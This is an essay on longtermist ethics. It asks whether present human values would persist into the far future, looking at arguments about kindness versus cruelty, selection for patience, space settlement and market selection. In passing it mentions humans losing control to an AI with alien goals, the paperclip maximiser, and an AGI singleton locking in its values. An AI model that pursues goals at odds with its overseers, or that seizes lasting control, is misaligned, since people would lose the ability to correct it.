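# Would Present Human Values, Including Good Will Towards Others, Carry Over into the Far Future?

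## The question and its terms

Whether present human values would carry over into the far future is a question in longtermism, the part of ethics that treats the welfare of people and other beings in the distant future as a major moral concern. The question is partly one of fact (how values change over very long periods) and partly one of judgement (whether a future guided by today's values would be worth having).

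In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz use a thought experiment to ask what would follow if current human values transferred broadly into the future. The agents who shape the far future, whether biological descendants or digital minds, would hold the whole present mix of values. That mix includes love, friendliness and altruism, but also sadism, hatred and the wish for revenge, along with the large share of human wants that have little to do with anyone else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that most human preferences about others are kind, but admit that this is hard to quantify.

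### Why the aims of future agents matter

Brauner and Grosse-Holz were writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They came to the thought experiment through the practical question of whether reducing the risk of human extinction does good. A future with humanity could be better or worse than one without, so the answer depends on what that future would contain. They assume that events billions of years away matter morally. For most of the argument, they also add up welfare across all beings, so an extra life makes the world better if it goes well and worse if it goes badly.

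On these assumptions, the expected number of future beings depends almost entirely on space settlement. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a one in a hundred chance of spreading through space, and that a settled universe would hold a million times as many beings as an Earthbound future. If we count the population of an Earthbound future as 1, settlement adds 10,000 to the expected total and the Earthbound future adds 0.99, so well over 99.9 per cent of expected future beings live after settlement. One can doubt these inputs, since fertility has fallen below replacement in many rich countries and a full universe may be far less likely than one in a hundred. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that such doubts defeat the conclusion only if probability falls as fast as value rises. Anyone who gives some credence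 to a slower fall still faces very large expected stakes. The arithmetic seems right, but it will not persuade readers who distrust all reasoning from small probabilities of enormous outcomes.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first tried to estimate the total welfare of the future by scaling up the present world, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals, but got no clear answer. Their model gave a positive total when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and a negative total when they used the square root of that number. The square root narrows the gap between a human and an insect and so gives more weight to wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than pleasure. They therefore turned to the aims of the agents who would control the future. A civilisation able to settle space would have tools powerful enough to make the world largely as it wished, and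 could use them to multiply happy lives or spread misery. Which it did would depend a great deal on what those agents wanted.

### Three questions in one

The thought experiment contains three questions, and answering yes to any one does not settle the others. Are present intentions towards others mostly kind? Would those intentions persist until agents in the far future acted on them? Would the resulting world be good?

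The thought experiment assumes that values, including kindness, will carry over, so it gives no reason to believe that they will. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves expect human morality to keep changing. They write that people today find many of their ancestors' moral views disgusting, and that those ancestors would find today's views equally repugnant.

Persistence is also not good in itself. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher (2021) notes that for a very long time most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to men who owned property. If the values of 1700 had carried over unchanged into the far future, few people now would welcome the result.

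Even kind and lasting intentions might produce a bad world, because people affect others in many ways they don't intend. Factory farming does enormous harm to animals, yet people developed it because they wanted to eat meat, not to hurt animals. Slave owners wanted wealth, and the slaves' suffering outweighed what the owners gained. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call such harm a side-effect and acknowledge that side-effects could outweigh intended benefits in the future, as they have in the past.

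A good world might also come about without much kindness. In *Why might the future be good?*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2013) describes two routes to a good future. In one, people whose lives are morally valuable pursue their own interests and bargain with each other, which produces a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people with altruistic values use their influence to make the world good. Only the second route depends on kind intentions surviving. However, bargaining offers nothing to beings who cannot bargain.

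### Preferences about others

Whether present intentions are mostly kind depends on which intentions one counts, and the everyday notion of selfishness is too imprecise for this purpose. An *other-regarding preference* is a preference about the world that a person would hold even if the outcome never affected them and they never learned of it. Parents enjoy knowing that their children are happy, but they would want their children to be happy even if they could never find out. A *self-regarding preference* depends on how the outcome affects the person who has it. Such a preference can still benefit others, as when a trader who cares only about his own income benefits his customers.

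Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the difference with two parties at war. Members of one party may want members of the other to die so that they can win and take the enemy's resources. That preference is self-regarding, however terrible its consequences. They may instead hate the enemy so intensely that they would want him to suffer even if they gained nothing by it, which is an other-regarding preference. Both preferences may lead to the same killing, but a treaty that handed over the resources would remove only the self-regarding reason for it. This matters for the far future, where greater wealth and better means of bargaining might leave few occasions to kill for gain without reducing hatred.

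Other-regarding preferences may be *positive* (that others fare well), *negative* (that others suffer) or neutral, like a wish that a beautiful building remain standing after one's death. Positive preferences also differ in reach. The *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts. It is usually described as widening from the family to the nation to all humans, and for some people to animals. A narrow circle does most harm to *powerless beings*, whose welfare depends on the choices of others. Farmed animals are the clearest present case. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add insects that settlers might carry to other planets to make those planets habitable, and digital minds that future agents might create to perform tasks, serve in experiments or provide entertainment. Digital minds could far outnumber the agents who made them, though it is uncertain whether they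 could feel.

### Good by whose lights

Preferences are called positive or negative by the standard of others' welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a different standard to judge whether a future would be good. They use *reflected preferences*, meaning what someone would want after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions. They don't specify those conditions. One person may imagine becoming far more intelligent and spending millions of years in philosophical discussion, while another may want to keep most present moral intuitions and only learn more facts, for example about the nature of consciousness.

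Future preferences are *parallel* to our reflected ones if they agree with them, *orthogonal* if they concern things we are neutral about, and *anti-parallel* if they value what we think bad. Suppose that after reflection we would want a certain class of beings to be free. Agents with parallel preferences would want the same, agents with orthogonal preferences would not care about these beings at all, and agents with anti-parallel preferences would want them unfree for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also mention the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an artificial intelligence with the wrong goal. Its preferences are orthogonal to ours because it wants paperclips and has no particular aversion to flourishing life, but it could still harm anyone in its way.

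Orthogonal preferences can lead to opposed actions among humans too. A conservationist wants to preserve an ecosystem, while someone worried about the suffering of wild animals may want it to shrink. Neither objects to the other's goal as such. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a conflict leaves far more room for trade and compromise than one in which each side hates what the other loves.

Negative and anti-parallel preferences coincide only if our reflected preferences favour everyone's welfare. A man who would still believe, after long reflection, that the cruel deserve to suffer has a negative preference, and future agents who shared it would be parallel to him. Reflected preferences also differ somewhat from person to person. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that people whose reflected values are very unusual have less reason to expect that future agents will want what they want.

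### What it means for values to persist

At least three things might last. One is a particular moral opinion, such as the view that slavery is wrong. Another is a general disposition, such as sympathy with someone in pain or a taste for revenge, whatever opinions it supports at the time. The third is the distribution of values across people, meaning how many people hold each value, how strongly they hold it, and how much power they have to act on it.

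People's opinions can change while their underlying values stay the same. Danaher notes that people sometimes remain committed to an abstract value like justice while developing new concrete conceptions of it, such as progressive taxation. Agreement can also hide differences in underlying values. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, observes that people with very different worldviews now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but that these goods are useful for a wide variety of goals. Two groups might agree about them for centuries and disagree only once both had enough to pursue their ultimate goals.

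The distribution of dispositions can shift even if every disposition survives. If one person in ten had a cruel streak, and that tenth came to control half of the world's resources, the future would look a good deal worse, though no human motive would have appeared or vanished. Evidence that sympathy is ancient and universal would therefore not show that the present distribution will last. The thought experiment concerns this distribution but includes no rule for weighing its parts, and counting people gives a different answer from counting resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest, as one possible measure, comparing the money that people spend on positive and on negative preferences.

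### Drift, selection and lock-in

*Value drift* is a change in the values of a person, group or civilisation that those who held the earlier values did not choose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it could be very strong and fast among digital minds, because the brain's physical structure, which gives all human cultures some common features, would no longer limit it.

*Selection* is change in which values are common because their holders multiply or gain influence faster than others. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, an essay that criticises Christiano's argument, models the process with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

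dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the whole population. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. For example, if a group starts at 1 per cent and spreads at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, the ratio of its members to the rest grows in proportion to e^(0.5t). After ten units of time, that ratio has risen from 1:99 to about 3:2, which makes the group 60 per cent of the population. If the group spreads through children and not through converts, this growth happens in the model without anyone changing their mind.

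*Lock-in* is a state in which some set of values keeps control for a very long time, with little chance of later change. Discussions of it often start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A tyranny or a world democracy could be a singleton. A singleton does not by itself amount to lock-in, because its values might change. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, one of those collected in *What is lock-in?*, therefore requires that an artificial general intelligence form the singleton and that its values not change over time, but it does not require those values to be good.

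### The main views

Brauner and Grosse-Holz hold that if powerful agents have mostly kind intentions, the future will probably be good, except by the standards of people who think preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. As *Should we expect the future to be good?* reconstructs his argument, Christiano thinks that long-run selection favours patience, so people who care about the distant future will come to shape it, and that their values will be not much worse than his own. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), expects our descendants to value mainly reproduction, unless a strong civilisation-wide government stops evolution or greatly slows it. Others think that whichever values are in control at some point might become locked in, so that neither drift nor selection could change them. Other critics accept that kind values could last but deny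 that this would be enough, because indifference to powerless beings, or the amount of suffering in a very large future, might outweigh the good that people intend.

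## The case that mostly kind intentions would make a good future

The thought experiment is part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's larger argument that powerful future agents would probably do more good than harm. Such agents could use their power for good or harm, so most of the argument concerns what they will want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that these agents' wishes about others will seldom directly oppose ours, and that the agents will therefore create more welfare than misery.

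### Why opposite aims seem unlikely

Some future agents may care about moral reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents to reflect under better conditions than ours and so reach preferences that overlap with those we would reach on reflection, though they find it hard to say how much. Other agents may not reflect at all. Their values may drift at random, or humans may lose control to an artificial intelligence whose goals are nothing like ours. In these cases Brauner and Grosse-Holz predict preferences that are orthogonal, or unrelated, to ours, because there are so many things an agent could value. An agent with preferences opposite to ours would have to single out the things we care about and want the reverse.

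Suppose there are 1,000 things an agent could care about, and we care about 10 of them. An agent that picks 10 at random, and is equally likely to favour or oppose each, will share an average of only 0.1 concerns with us (10 × 10 / 1,000). It will agree with us on half of that overlap and oppose us on the other half, and nearly everything else it wants will be neutral to us. The variety of possible values therefore makes opposition and agreement equally unlikely, so any tilt towards agreement has to come from something else, such as reflection or descent from human values.

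A sadist cares about the same thing as a kind person, how someone else feels, but wants it to be bad. So if our reflected preferences favour everyone's welfare, humanity already contains the anti-parallel preferences that would be so improbable in a random mind. Future values that descend from human ones could therefore include cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this, which is why they ask what would happen if current values transferred broadly. In that case the variety of possible values doesn't make cruelty unlikely, and they have to show that it is much less common than kindness.

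### Why kindness seems to outweigh cruelty

The case for this appears in a short appendix and rests on general observations rather than measurements. According to the appendix, most people, past and present, intend to be loving, friendly or altruistic more than they intend to hurt, hate or take revenge. Kind preferences also seem to be more general. Most people would, other things being equal, prefer all humans or animals to be happy, whereas fewer have a general preference for suffering. Someone who hates usually hates a particular person or group, and may wish everyone else well. The weak point is the condition "other things being equal", because a person may sincerely prefer that all animals be happy and still give up nothing for it. A preference that nearly everyone holds may therefore have little effect on behavior.

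Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that societies have rules against hurting others (or at least some others) but not against helping them. If these rules last, they will discourage cruelty in the future too, and people may act more kindly than they would prefer to. Suppose 5 per cent of a society would like to make a group of powerless beings suffer, and the other 95 per cent would rather they did not. Under many forms of government, fewer than 5 per cent will inflict suffering on the group, because the majority will pass laws against it and some of the minority will obey them.

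This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even complete egoists would ban assault to protect themselves from one another. Laws against cruelty to animals are better evidence of concern for others, because animals cannot reciprocate. Some laws have also forbidden helping others, such as the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which punished people who helped slaves escape. The example of the 5 per cent depends on everyone else objecting. If 5 per cent wanted to hurt the group, 5 per cent objected and 90 per cent did not care, there might be no law against it. A dictator with cruel tastes would not need majority support.

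Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people cause a great deal of suffering today, but they attribute most of it to indifference or laziness and little to malice. They also point to a long historical decline in cruelty and violence. They allow that people might revert to an earlier nature, but think the trend more likely reflects moral progress. If most present harm does come from indifference, that supports their claim that malice is rare, but it also shows that widespread goodwill achieves little when acting on it takes effort or sacrifice.

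Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest comparing spending on kind and hostile preferences, and they look to public budgets, though they give no figures. They think some state spending clearly serves kind preferences. They are less sure that whole budgets serve hostile ones, although they count at least part of military spending. The comparison seems to favour kindness, but the totals would mean little until the spending was sorted by motive. Public health care is partly insurance that voters buy for themselves, and governments mostly pay for armies to defend or win something, not to make foreigners suffer. Without the self-interested spending, both totals might be small. Experiments on kindness and malice can separate these motives better than budgets can.

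### From intentions to welfare

Suppose that kind preferences greatly outweigh cruel ones. The prospects for the powerful agents themselves look good even without much kindness. War is destructive, so two parties that care nothing for each other can both gain from a settlement if they have good institutions for reaching one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a civilisation that had avoided extinction long enough to settle space would probably be good at coordination, because averting many extinction risks requires it.

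The welfare of powerless beings is harder to predict. If their makers are indifferent to them, it will depend on side effects and on how such beings feel by default. For animals, the default may be bad. An animal that dies of an injury loses all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much, so evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Designed digital minds need not share this history, and nobody knows what their default welfare would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even slight concern would lead the makers to give such minds good lives. They see a possible exception if suffering made the minds much more productive, but expect that makers could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity.

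Their optimism rests mainly on a further possibility, that future agents might create minds purely for how those minds would feel. Altruists could simulate many minds in bliss, and sadists many in agony. Such minds might produce far more welfare or misery per unit of resources than minds built for work. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, only a fraction of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of the experience is intense. Designers who aimed only at experience could avoid most of this overhead, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest the gain might be several orders of magnitude. The balance of the future would then depend mostly on how many resources altruists and sadists devoted to creating such minds, and they expect altruists to devote far more.

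Some invented numbers show what this requires. Let altruists spend 2 per cent of all resources on happy minds, and sadists 0.05 per cent on miserable ones, a ratio of 40 to 1. Everyone else spends the remaining 97.95 per cent on projects that use slightly unhappy sentient workers, and each per cent produces one unit of misery. If each per cent that altruists or sadists spend produces k units of welfare or misery, the total is

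2k − 0.05k − 97.95

which is positive when k is greater than about 50. If altruists and sadists each spent a tenth as much, k would have to exceed about 510. A small altruistic minority could therefore outweigh neglect on an enormous scale, but only if purpose-built minds were very efficient, and nobody has yet built one. The calculation also treats bliss and agony as equally easy to produce. If sadists could produce more than 40 times as much misery per unit as altruists could produce welfare, the deliberate effects would be bad on balance, quite apart from any moral view that gives suffering extra weight.

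Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that the good futures would contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, so their argument doesn't require most futures to be good. They expect agents in most bad futures to be selfish or to care about things that are neutral to us, and so to spend very little on deliberately producing misery. Agents might create suffering minds to blackmail altruists, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. A more serious complication is that economic and political systems often produce outcomes that don't match what individuals want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to have better ways of settling disagreements, but concede that if this is wrong, those agents' actions may be unrelated to our preferences even when their values are not. They conclude that settling space looks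 good on a majority of views that value welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority.

### Good and evil for their own sake

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks people sometimes bring about good things simply because they are good, but rarely bring about bad things simply because they are bad. The people behind even the worst atrocities have typically had some other goal, with the suffering as a means or a side effect. He suggests that sadists, too, may act partly to maintain power and signal status.

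MacAskill uses this asymmetry to compare the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, with the worst, anti-eutopia. It is easy to explain how a world of long, flourishing lives might come about, because people want such lives for themselves and sometimes for others. It is harder to explain why anyone would fill the cosmos with miserable people, since those who create realistic dystopias usually have some other goal. MacAskill grants that anti-eutopia would be more bad than eutopia would be good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones. But he thinks eutopia is so much more likely that there is some reason to expect a good future.

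MacAskill's claim about motives differs slightly from the one in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's appendix. If a torturer acts only to keep power, his preference is self-regarding and doesn't count as a negative preference about others. That makes malice rarer than a count of cruel acts would suggest. But the victim suffers just as much, and torture would continue for as long as it helped someone to keep power. MacAskill's asymmetry is therefore most reassuring about futures in which people no longer gain anything by being cruel.

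Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that people rarely or never do evil for its own sake, but deny that this makes a good future likely. They point out that eutopia may be more likely than anti-eutopia, but a moderately bad future may be more likely than either. They also argue that harming is much easier than helping. A driver in a crowded city could kill many people on any day, but could almost never save as many single-handedly. A body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can make the whole fail. People who pursue small benefits for themselves and those close to them will therefore tend to do larger harm to others, and accidents will do harm more often than good.

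The point about accidents seems right, and it counts against any argument that looks only at what people intend. Persson and Savulescu add that humans have built weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. This is less convincing, because vaccination has saved far more lives than nuclear weapons have taken, although it took many people many years. Far more people want to preserve life than to destroy it, so they may achieve more in total even though each act of preservation is harder. Brauner and Grosse-Holz could also reply that technology for creating happy minds would do as much good as weapons of mass destruction could do harm. Who is right would then depend on whether such technology will exist, and whether people will use it enough to outweigh the damage they do by accident or neglect.

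### Forty to one, or ten to one

Brauner and Grosse-Holz quantify the balance between kind and hostile aims only once, in a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed inputs). The estimate is for people whose main aim is to prevent suffering and who give no weight to creating happiness. They may see nothing to gain from settling space, since even a mostly happy civilisation would add some suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that the universe may already contain beings who suffer, and that future agents might help them.

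Their calculation covers only the resources that agents spend on preferences parallel or anti-parallel to ours. It leaves out everything spent on orthogonal aims, which might be most of what agents have. They assume that agents spend 40 times as much on parallel preferences as on anti-parallel ones. They put the probability that we would come to see the universe as already full of beings or things that matter morally at 20 per cent, and suppose that altruists would in that case devote 25 per cent of their resources to relieving what is bad there. They also assume that a unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create, and that self-regarding activity has no effect on average on the beings already out there. This gives:

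- new suffering: 1/40 = 2.5 per cent of the resources
- relief of existing suffering: 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) = about 4.9 per cent, which they round to 5

On these assumptions, future agents would relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because altruists might run out of existing suffering to relieve before they used the full 25 per cent.

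Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a long critique of their essay, accepts the other inputs but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. Hostile aims then take up 10 per cent of the resources and relief only 4.5 per cent, so future agents would create more than twice as much suffering as they relieved. The result changes sign at a ratio r for which

1/r = 0.05 × (1 − 1/r)

which gives r = 21. Strictly, a ratio of 40 to 1 means that hostile aims receive one part in 41, not one in 40, and with that correction the break-even ratio is exactly 20.

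| Kind to hostile spending | Creates suffering | Relieves suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 21 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 10% | 4.5% |

The other inputs matter just as much. If the probability that the universe already contains such beings were 10 per cent instead of 20, the break-even ratio would rise to about 40 to 1, and the original margin would disappear even if views of human kindness stayed the same.

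Both ratios are guesses: Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs "wild guesses", and DiGiovanni supports his figure with general arguments, not data. He expects the agents who spread most successfully to want more life for its own sake, and to increase suffering as a by-product. Sadism plays little part in his argument. If these agents tried to help extraterrestrials by enlarging alien populations, for example, they might add to extreme suffering while meaning well. One could therefore accept that kind intentions outnumber cruel ones by 40 to 1 and still prefer his figure, because it takes into account the results of well-meaning actions as well as the intentions behind them.

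The revision reverses the result only for people who give little or no weight to creating happiness. For someone who counts a unit of happiness as equal to a unit of suffering, a ratio of 10 to 1 still means that about 90 per cent of these resources do good and 10 per cent do harm. The size of the side-effects, which the estimate largely leaves out, matters much more to such a person than whether the ratio is 40 to 1 or 10 to 1.

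### Whether evolution explains the optimism

In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) asks where people get the intuitions behind their belief that preventing human extinction is good in the very long run. That belief depends on weighing many uncertain considerations, including what aliens might do and what everyone may have overlooked. Two experts who knew all the arguments could still disagree because their intuitions about the weights differed. Buhler suggests that evolution may have favoured optimistic intuitions because people who wanted humanity to continue and grow had more children, whether or not they were right. This is an *evolutionary debunking argument*, which undermines a belief by explaining its evolutionary origin. Buhler does not claim that it supports pessimism, since a reason to distrust optimism is not a reason to believe the opposite.

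In the comments on *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, a reader named Cody replies that one can invent an evolutionary explanation for almost any belief. Pessimism might also have helped people to survive by alerting them to danger. Cody argues that to debunk a belief, one needs findings from evolutionary psychology that selection best explains it, and that nobody has shown that views about the distant future are even heritable. Evolution more plausibly favoured a desire for sex and for looking after children than opinions about future populations. Many people also feel that there is no moral reason to create extra happy lives, which is surprising if selection strongly favoured the opposite intuition.

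Buhler answers that most people who feel this way have no view about the very long run, and that among those who do, wanting to save and enlarge humanity still seems better for survival and reproduction than wanting the opposite. This does not provide the evidence demanded, and the evolutionary story remains only a possibility. A second commenter, Richard, objects that all reasoning requires judgement calls, including the belief that there is an external world, so a standard that excluded them would lead to complete scepticism. Buhler replies that he asks only whether these particular judgements are reliable. This is a fair question because people quickly learn when their everyday judgements are wrong, but get no such correction about events millions of years away.

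The doubt applies most strongly to guesses about how far deliberate good would outweigh side-effects in a civilisation nobody has seen. It applies less to the claim that people now wish each other well more often than ill, because observers can check that against what people do.

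## The case that long-run selection favours patient altruists

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argues that selection among far-sighted agents favours patience, whatever else those agents want, and he expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present. Many people fear that competition will remove kind intentions, because those who spend their resources on others will lose ground to those who don't, but he thinks this fear is mistaken about what selection rewards.

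### Why selection might reward patience

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of herself. If the altruist started making people happy at once and let her rival expand unchecked, she would soon have little influence left. A far-sighted altruist would instead act much like her rival. She would protect herself, gather resources and raise successors who shared her aims, or join with others to contain the rival. She would start making people happy later, when this no longer weakened her position. While the competition lasted, selection would therefore have no difference in behaviour to act on.

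Christiano gives three examples of how patient agents behave differently from those who want things soon. Patient investors save more and eventually own more. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it (whether they do is an empirical question). And people who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, while others try to win today's disputes. He concludes that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care what happens then. He accepts that something might block this process indefinitely, but still calls it "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

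On this view, selection favours altruism because many selfish wishes are short-lived. A person's wish for their own comfort ends when they die, but their wish that people fare well can guide others long afterwards. Someone who expected to live for ten thousand years, or who thought of their distant copies as themselves, could still be both selfish and patient. Christiano leaves this possibility open, since he says that preferences about "what happens to me" will die off at least on a narrow conception of personal identity.

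### Why history looks different

Christiano gives two reasons why several billion years of evolution have not produced more patient altruists, as one might expect if selection favours patience over selfishness.

First, animals do not plan backwards from distant goals. A squirrel buries nuts because it has an urge to, and evolution favoured squirrels with that urge. Evolution could not produce animals that gathered resources purely as a means to some remote end, so it produced animals that wanted the resources, or the things that led to them. Christiano sees a similar pattern in organisations, where those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while the others find it hard to pursue expansion as a means without compromising their original purpose.

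The second reason is that humans pass on their values unreliably. Parents who care about the distant future cannot ensure that their children will. A charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, and their values slowly move the foundation back towards the average. These losses can cancel the advantage of a much higher birth rate. If altruists had 50 per cent more children than everyone else, but only half of those children became altruists, each generation of altruists would be only three-quarters as large, relative to the rest, as the one before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), unless other families supplied converts.

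Patience could therefore win only if agents learned to pursue expansion purely as a means and could pass on their values intact. Christiano expects machine intelligence to make it possible to pass on values intact, because its makers could choose the next generation's values directly. A reader of his post objected that he was assuming humans would build such systems before much more selection had taken place and give them altruistic values, and that the systems would compete successfully with less stable competitors.

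Christiano conceded that human values might change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle the problem above 50 per cent but below 90 per cent. On the last point, he replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could prevail only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive unless they had no competitors.

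The concession, though made in a comment thread, is important because selection for patience takes centuries, while a transition to machine intelligence might take decades. If values changed during that transition, faithful copying would then preserve the changed values, and patience would not restore the earlier ones.

### What patient people want

Even if patient people come to shape the future, Christiano still has to show that they want something good. He suggests setting aside everything people want for the near term and asking what remains. He expects the remainder to resemble people's stated moral views, with much disagreement, though he expects reflection to narrow it. He also thinks preferences tend to drift towards more universal concern once people have met their basic needs. If people bargained successfully, he expects their combined long-term aims to produce a future perhaps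 10 times worse than his own values would, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that his observations come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

A future that achieved a tenth of what Christiano hopes for could still be enormously good. But his estimate is a factor, which can describe only how far a good future falls short. It doesn't account for the possibility that some patient people want outcomes he would think terrible, and get them, in which case the result could be worse than nothing.

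Christiano also thinks that altruists could create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure their successors can be happy. A population might crave survival without enjoying it, and self-interest would not lead its members to change themselves. This resembles Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that a small minority who create happy minds on purpose could outweigh everyone else. Like them, Christiano has no measurements of how much more altruists would achieve per unit of resources, and he calls his reasoning here "mostly vague hand-waving".

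### The cost of altruism in settling space

An altruist who postpones spending still has altruistic aims, and these might slow her down. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, tries to estimate how much such aims would slow space settlement. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and produce little welfare or even misery. Shulman argues that the two would be almost equally competitive. If they split the accessible universe evenly and without waste, the outcome could be half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians took everything.

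Both civilisations would send out probes that travel near the physical speed limit and build more probes on arrival. Each probe would need vast amounts of information for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to produce welfare later might add one part in a billion to that information. Most of the probe's mass would be fuel and machinery, so the instruction might slow the journey by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

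The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to reach them, so the race ends after some billions of light years. In an endless race, even this handicap would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. The result also depends on the handicap being tiny. If altruism slowed the Eudaimonians' probes by 1 per cent, they would fall 100 million light years behind over 10 billion light years. That is many times the distance between neighbouring large galaxies, so the Locusts would reach most distant galaxies first.

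The Locusts might also gain from being willing to dismantle whole solar systems for a slight increase in speed, which Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would do the same early on, when extra speed would win them more resources than it used up. They would cut back as the accessible universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached. In the comments Hanson broadly agrees, but points out that this strategy takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answers that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

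Shulman also has a partial answer to the problem of bad copying. Computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct errors, so a probe's goals should mutate far less often than an animal's genes. But someone must first write the goal down correctly, and one commenter doubted that people would pay for distant happiness that brought them no benefit. Shulman thought a project that promised defence, scientific information or other valued things would attract more support than one that only made replicators.

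The argument is weakest on what happens after settlement. The same commenter worried that settlers might have to devote all their resources to defence against attackers. Shulman replied that stars are very far apart, and that settlers who feared attack could use their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years. How much this would help depends on whether defence is easier than attack. In the comments on Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), one reader puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent, and so guesses that ignoring the threat from locusts would lose roughly 20 per cent of the expected value. Nobody has evidence about war between stars, but whether defence has the advantage matters much more to Shulman's conclusion than the exact mass of a probe's memory.

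### Patience in markets

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied a more modest version of Christiano's claim by asking whether markets move wealth towards people with particular traits. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they show that, in a bounded economy where resources are allocated so that nobody could gain without someone else losing, only people's discount factors and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives in the long run. A *discount factor* of 0.99 means that a person values a benefit next year at 99 per cent of the same benefit now, so a higher factor means more patience.

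Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a simple formula for the case in which each period's events are independent and have fixed probabilities. Each trader has a survival index

s = log β − I

where β is the discount factor and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. If the true probability of each event is p and the trader believes it to be q, then I is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the events, which is zero when the beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, in the sense that his consumption falls towards zero. Attitudes to risk make no difference.

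Take two investors with equal starting wealth, correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, which makes each spend a fixed fraction of his wealth every year. With a discount factor of 0.99 the patient one spends 1 per cent and invests the rest. With a factor of 0.97 the other spends 3 per cent. Since both earn the same return, the ratio of their wealth after t years is

(0.99/0.97)^t

After 30 years the patient investor is only 1.8 times as rich as the impatient one. After 225 years he holds about 99 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 500 years he is about 27,000 times as rich. But the impatient investor consumes three times as much at first, and continues to consume more for about 54 years.

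Mistaken beliefs can cancel the advantage of patience. Suppose that each year's returns depend on a fair coin, but the patient investor believes it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. His I is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204, almost exactly the difference between log 0.99 and log 0.97. If he believed 70 per cent, his I would be about 0.087, and the less patient investor with correct beliefs would drive him out. Similarly, a patient altruist whose beliefs were wrong enough would lose her influence to a less patient person with more accurate ones.

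Blume and Easley make strong assumptions. Their traders live forever and never become less patient, which removes the problem of unreliable heirs. In real families, a patient person controls a fortune for only about 30 years before someone else inherits it. Blume and Easley also assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event. If markets are incomplete, overly optimistic traders may push up asset prices until better-informed traders choose to save less and disappear from the market.

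In a growing economy, a trader's survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to him as he gets richer. If growth is fast enough, traders for whom it loses value slowly can overtake more patient ones. This might help altruists of Christiano's kind, who think twice as many happy people are twice as good and so never have enough. It would equally help someone who wanted as many copies of himself as possible.

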